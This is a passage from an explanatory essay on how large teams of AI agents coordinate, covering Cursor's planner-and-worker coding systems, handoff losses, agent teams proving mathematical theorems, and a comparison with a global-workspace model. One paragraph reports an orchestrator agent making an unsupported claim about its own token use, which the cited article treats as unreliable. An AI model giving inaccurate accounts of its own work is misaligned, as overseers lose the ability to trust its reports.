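Another agent, the integrator, checked every change before it entered the shared code. Hundreds of workers depended on this one agent, so it soon became a bottleneck, and Cursor removed it. A designer might add such a serial stage to guarantee unity, but here its drawbacks outweighed its benefits. Requiring every change to be free of errors had a similar effect, because one small mistake could stop the whole system while many agents rushed to fix it and got in one another's way. Cursor therefore accepted a small, steady rate of errors and suggested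 having an agent clean up the code before release.

In the final design for the browser project, a root planner was responsible for the whole project and could hand parts of it to subplanners, which could divide their parts further. Each worker had its own copy of the code and did not communicate with other workers. When a worker finished, it sent the planner that had requested the task a single report, including any concerns and discoveries. The system ran for a week with up to several hundred agents at a time and made about 1,000 changes an hour at its peak.

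Reports that pass through several layers can lose information. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes a subagent that finds a flaw in a login system while another is reviewing the program's overall design. The orchestrator has to notice that the finding matters to the second agent and pass it on, and after several such handoffs important details are often lost. If all the agents can write to a shared store, the finding is available immediately, but then nobody prevents duplicate work, and two agents may keep answering each other's notes without making progress.

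An orchestrator can also waste time supervising. *The Orchestrator's Tax*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, describes one that kept checking the status of its four subagents. The article treats the resulting delay as well established because the logs recorded the time. The orchestrator also claimed that these checks used more tokens than the duplicated work, but the article treats that claim as unreliable because there was no exact token count. The same caution applies to any account of a team's failures that relies on what the agents wrote about themselves.

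### The same task with two designs

Most of these accounts have no control group. The closest to a controlled test is Cursor's July 2026 comparison of its old design with a new one. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin) describes how both designs tried to build a database engine from the 835-page manual of SQLite, a widely used database. Both used the same models and had the same amount of time, and the grading test was hidden from the agents.

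The old design had planners, but they still clashed. Sometimes two planners built the same component in different ways without knowing about each other, which Lin calls "split-brain design". At other times they knew about each other and kept undoing each other's changes. In the new design, planners must divide the work so that no two branches decide the same question. Agents record decisions in shared documents, and code that depends on a decision links to the document. If two documents contradict each other, another agent reconciles them. A neutral agent also resolves conflicting edits, because workers had tended either to overwrite the other agent's change or to abandon their own.

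The largest difference appeared with the model Grok 4.5.

| Measure, Grok 4.5 | Old design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the code in the first two hours | 68,000 | About 970 |
| Conflicts between edits | More than 70,000 in about two hours | Fewer than 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate code packages | 54, including three for SQL | 9 |

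Conflicts fell partly because the agents made fewer changes. The old design had about one conflict per change. If the new one kept up its pace for all four hours, it made about 1,900 changes and could have had as many as one conflict for every two changes, so the rate may have fallen by only half. The three separate SQL packages are better evidence of disunity than the number of conflicts, because agents can write rival versions of a component in different files without their edits conflicting.

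Much of this would not have shown up in test scores. With Fable 5 as planner and a cheaper model, Composer 2.5, as worker, both designs eventually passed every test, but the old one needed 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908. A badly coordinated team can apparently still reach the goal if it has enough resources to make up for the waste.

The comparison suggests that organisation matters even when the models stay the same, but it can't show which change helped, because Cursor made many at once, including more shared information and clearer rules about who decides. Cursor also chose a task that had been difficult for the old design and described one run of each design per combination of models, so some of the differences could be luck.

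Such large, independent teams were also unusual. In a late 2025 study cited by The Decoder, 68 percent of agents in commercial use took no more than ten steps before a person intervened.

### Proofs by a thousand agents and by ten thousand

Large teams have an unusual advantage in mathematics because a computer can check whether the pieces of a proof fit together. In September 2026, Anthropic published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Dozens of Claude agents produced it in 11 days, proving about 30,000 intermediate theorems along the way. Earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively.

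The successful attempt used Prove2Me, a platform developed at Columbia University. It keeps a graph of theorem statements that shows which results depend on which others, and agents used the graph to choose what to prove next. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia group's account, reports that the agents had duplicated work without this graph. The agents needed to share relatively little, because an agent can use a theorem after reading only its statement, which is often a few lines, while the proof may run to thousands. The researcher in charge occasionally set priorities, for instance by asking for one important theorem to be finished soon, but no central stage had to approve every step.

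Two months later, Anthropic did the same with 1,000 agents. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agents used general tools and a shared database. *1 000 agents IA et 30 heures pour vérifier un théorème* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that one agent led the other 999 without human direction, and that they finished in 30 hours. This was about nine times faster than the earlier run, with at least ten times as many agents. Because the model was also newer, the effect of the larger team can't be separated from that of the model.

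The largest of these teams worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's agents proved that the speed of a fluid can become infinite under a smooth outside force. OpenAI divided the agents into groups, and agents could message only members of their own group. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once, and the result came 88 hours after the first agents started.

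People made several of the main decisions. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes OpenAI's mathematicians as directing the agents. The staff told some groups to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. When a team of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and put them into new prompts. OpenAI does not say how often the staff did this or how the agents within a group divided their work.

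The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on the problem and sent 2.7 million messages, or about one for every 48,000 tokens. If 10,000 agents had worked the whole time, each would have sent about three messages an hour. By this measure they mostly worked alone. They did not need to act as one, because a single correct proof was enough and failed attempts did not affect it. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost in the millions of dollars, so the failed attempts may have been expensive.

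### Orchestrators and workspaces

None of these teams has all the features of a global workspace. The next table shows who made the plan and what the agents shared.

| Team | Instances | Who chose the plan | What agents received | Shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research feature | 1 lead, usually 3–5 subagents | The lead | Separate orders | The lead's saved plan, for the lead's own use |
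| Carlini's compiler | 16 | Each agent for itself | General instructions at the start of each session | Code, notes and task locks |
| Cursor's browser | Up to several hundred | A root planner and subplanners | Separate orders | Code |
| Cursor's database, new design | Hundreds | Planners, each for one part | Separate orders, plus a common guide at the start | Code, design documents and the guide |
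| Fermat, first proof | Dozens | The agents, with occasional human priorities | Access to the graph | Graph of theorem statements |
| Navier–Stokes | About 10,000 in the successful group | OpenAI staff at the top level | A version of the problem, later ideas from other groups | Not described |

An orchestrator usually sends each worker different instructions, like the head chef in the kitchen example, rather than broadcasting to all of them. Separate instructions save tokens and keep irrelevant material out of the workers' contexts, but the orchestrator has to predict what each worker needs, which it might not be able to do in Anthropic's login example. Broadcasting is useful when no agent can predict which others will need a piece of information.

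The two also select differently. A planner decides because of its rank, not because its content has won a competition. A worker that discovers a fatal flaw can only report it, and the planner may ignore the report. Rank settles disputes quickly and predictably, but it also lets a planner impose a bad idea on hundreds of workers.

An orchestrator also has much more capacity than a workspace, since it can keep an entire plan and many reports in its context. Cursor's system has many planners working simultaneously, so it has no single serial bottleneck. It coordinates them by assigning each question to one planner. This is closer to Redgrave and colleagues' separate selectors for separate outputs than to a workspace that handles one thing at a time.

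Two examples come closer to a workspace. One is Cursor's Field Guide, a folder of lessons that the agents write for one another. Every new agent automatically receives its index page. The agents must keep the guide within a fixed number of lines, so possible entries compete for space. But the guide reaches agents only when they start, and it contains lasting lessons rather than the current plan. The other example is OpenAI's use of the Euler result, in which one group's discovery went to many other agents and changed what they worked on. The discovery spread because it was important, as the theory describes, but people selected it.

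Cursor also found a way to spread a decision without a broadcast. An agent may change a central part of the program if it leaves a comment explaining why. Any code that relied on the old version then fails to compile, and the agents working on that code find the comment and adapt. Only the affected agents read the explanation, when they need it, and the others can continue uninterrupted.
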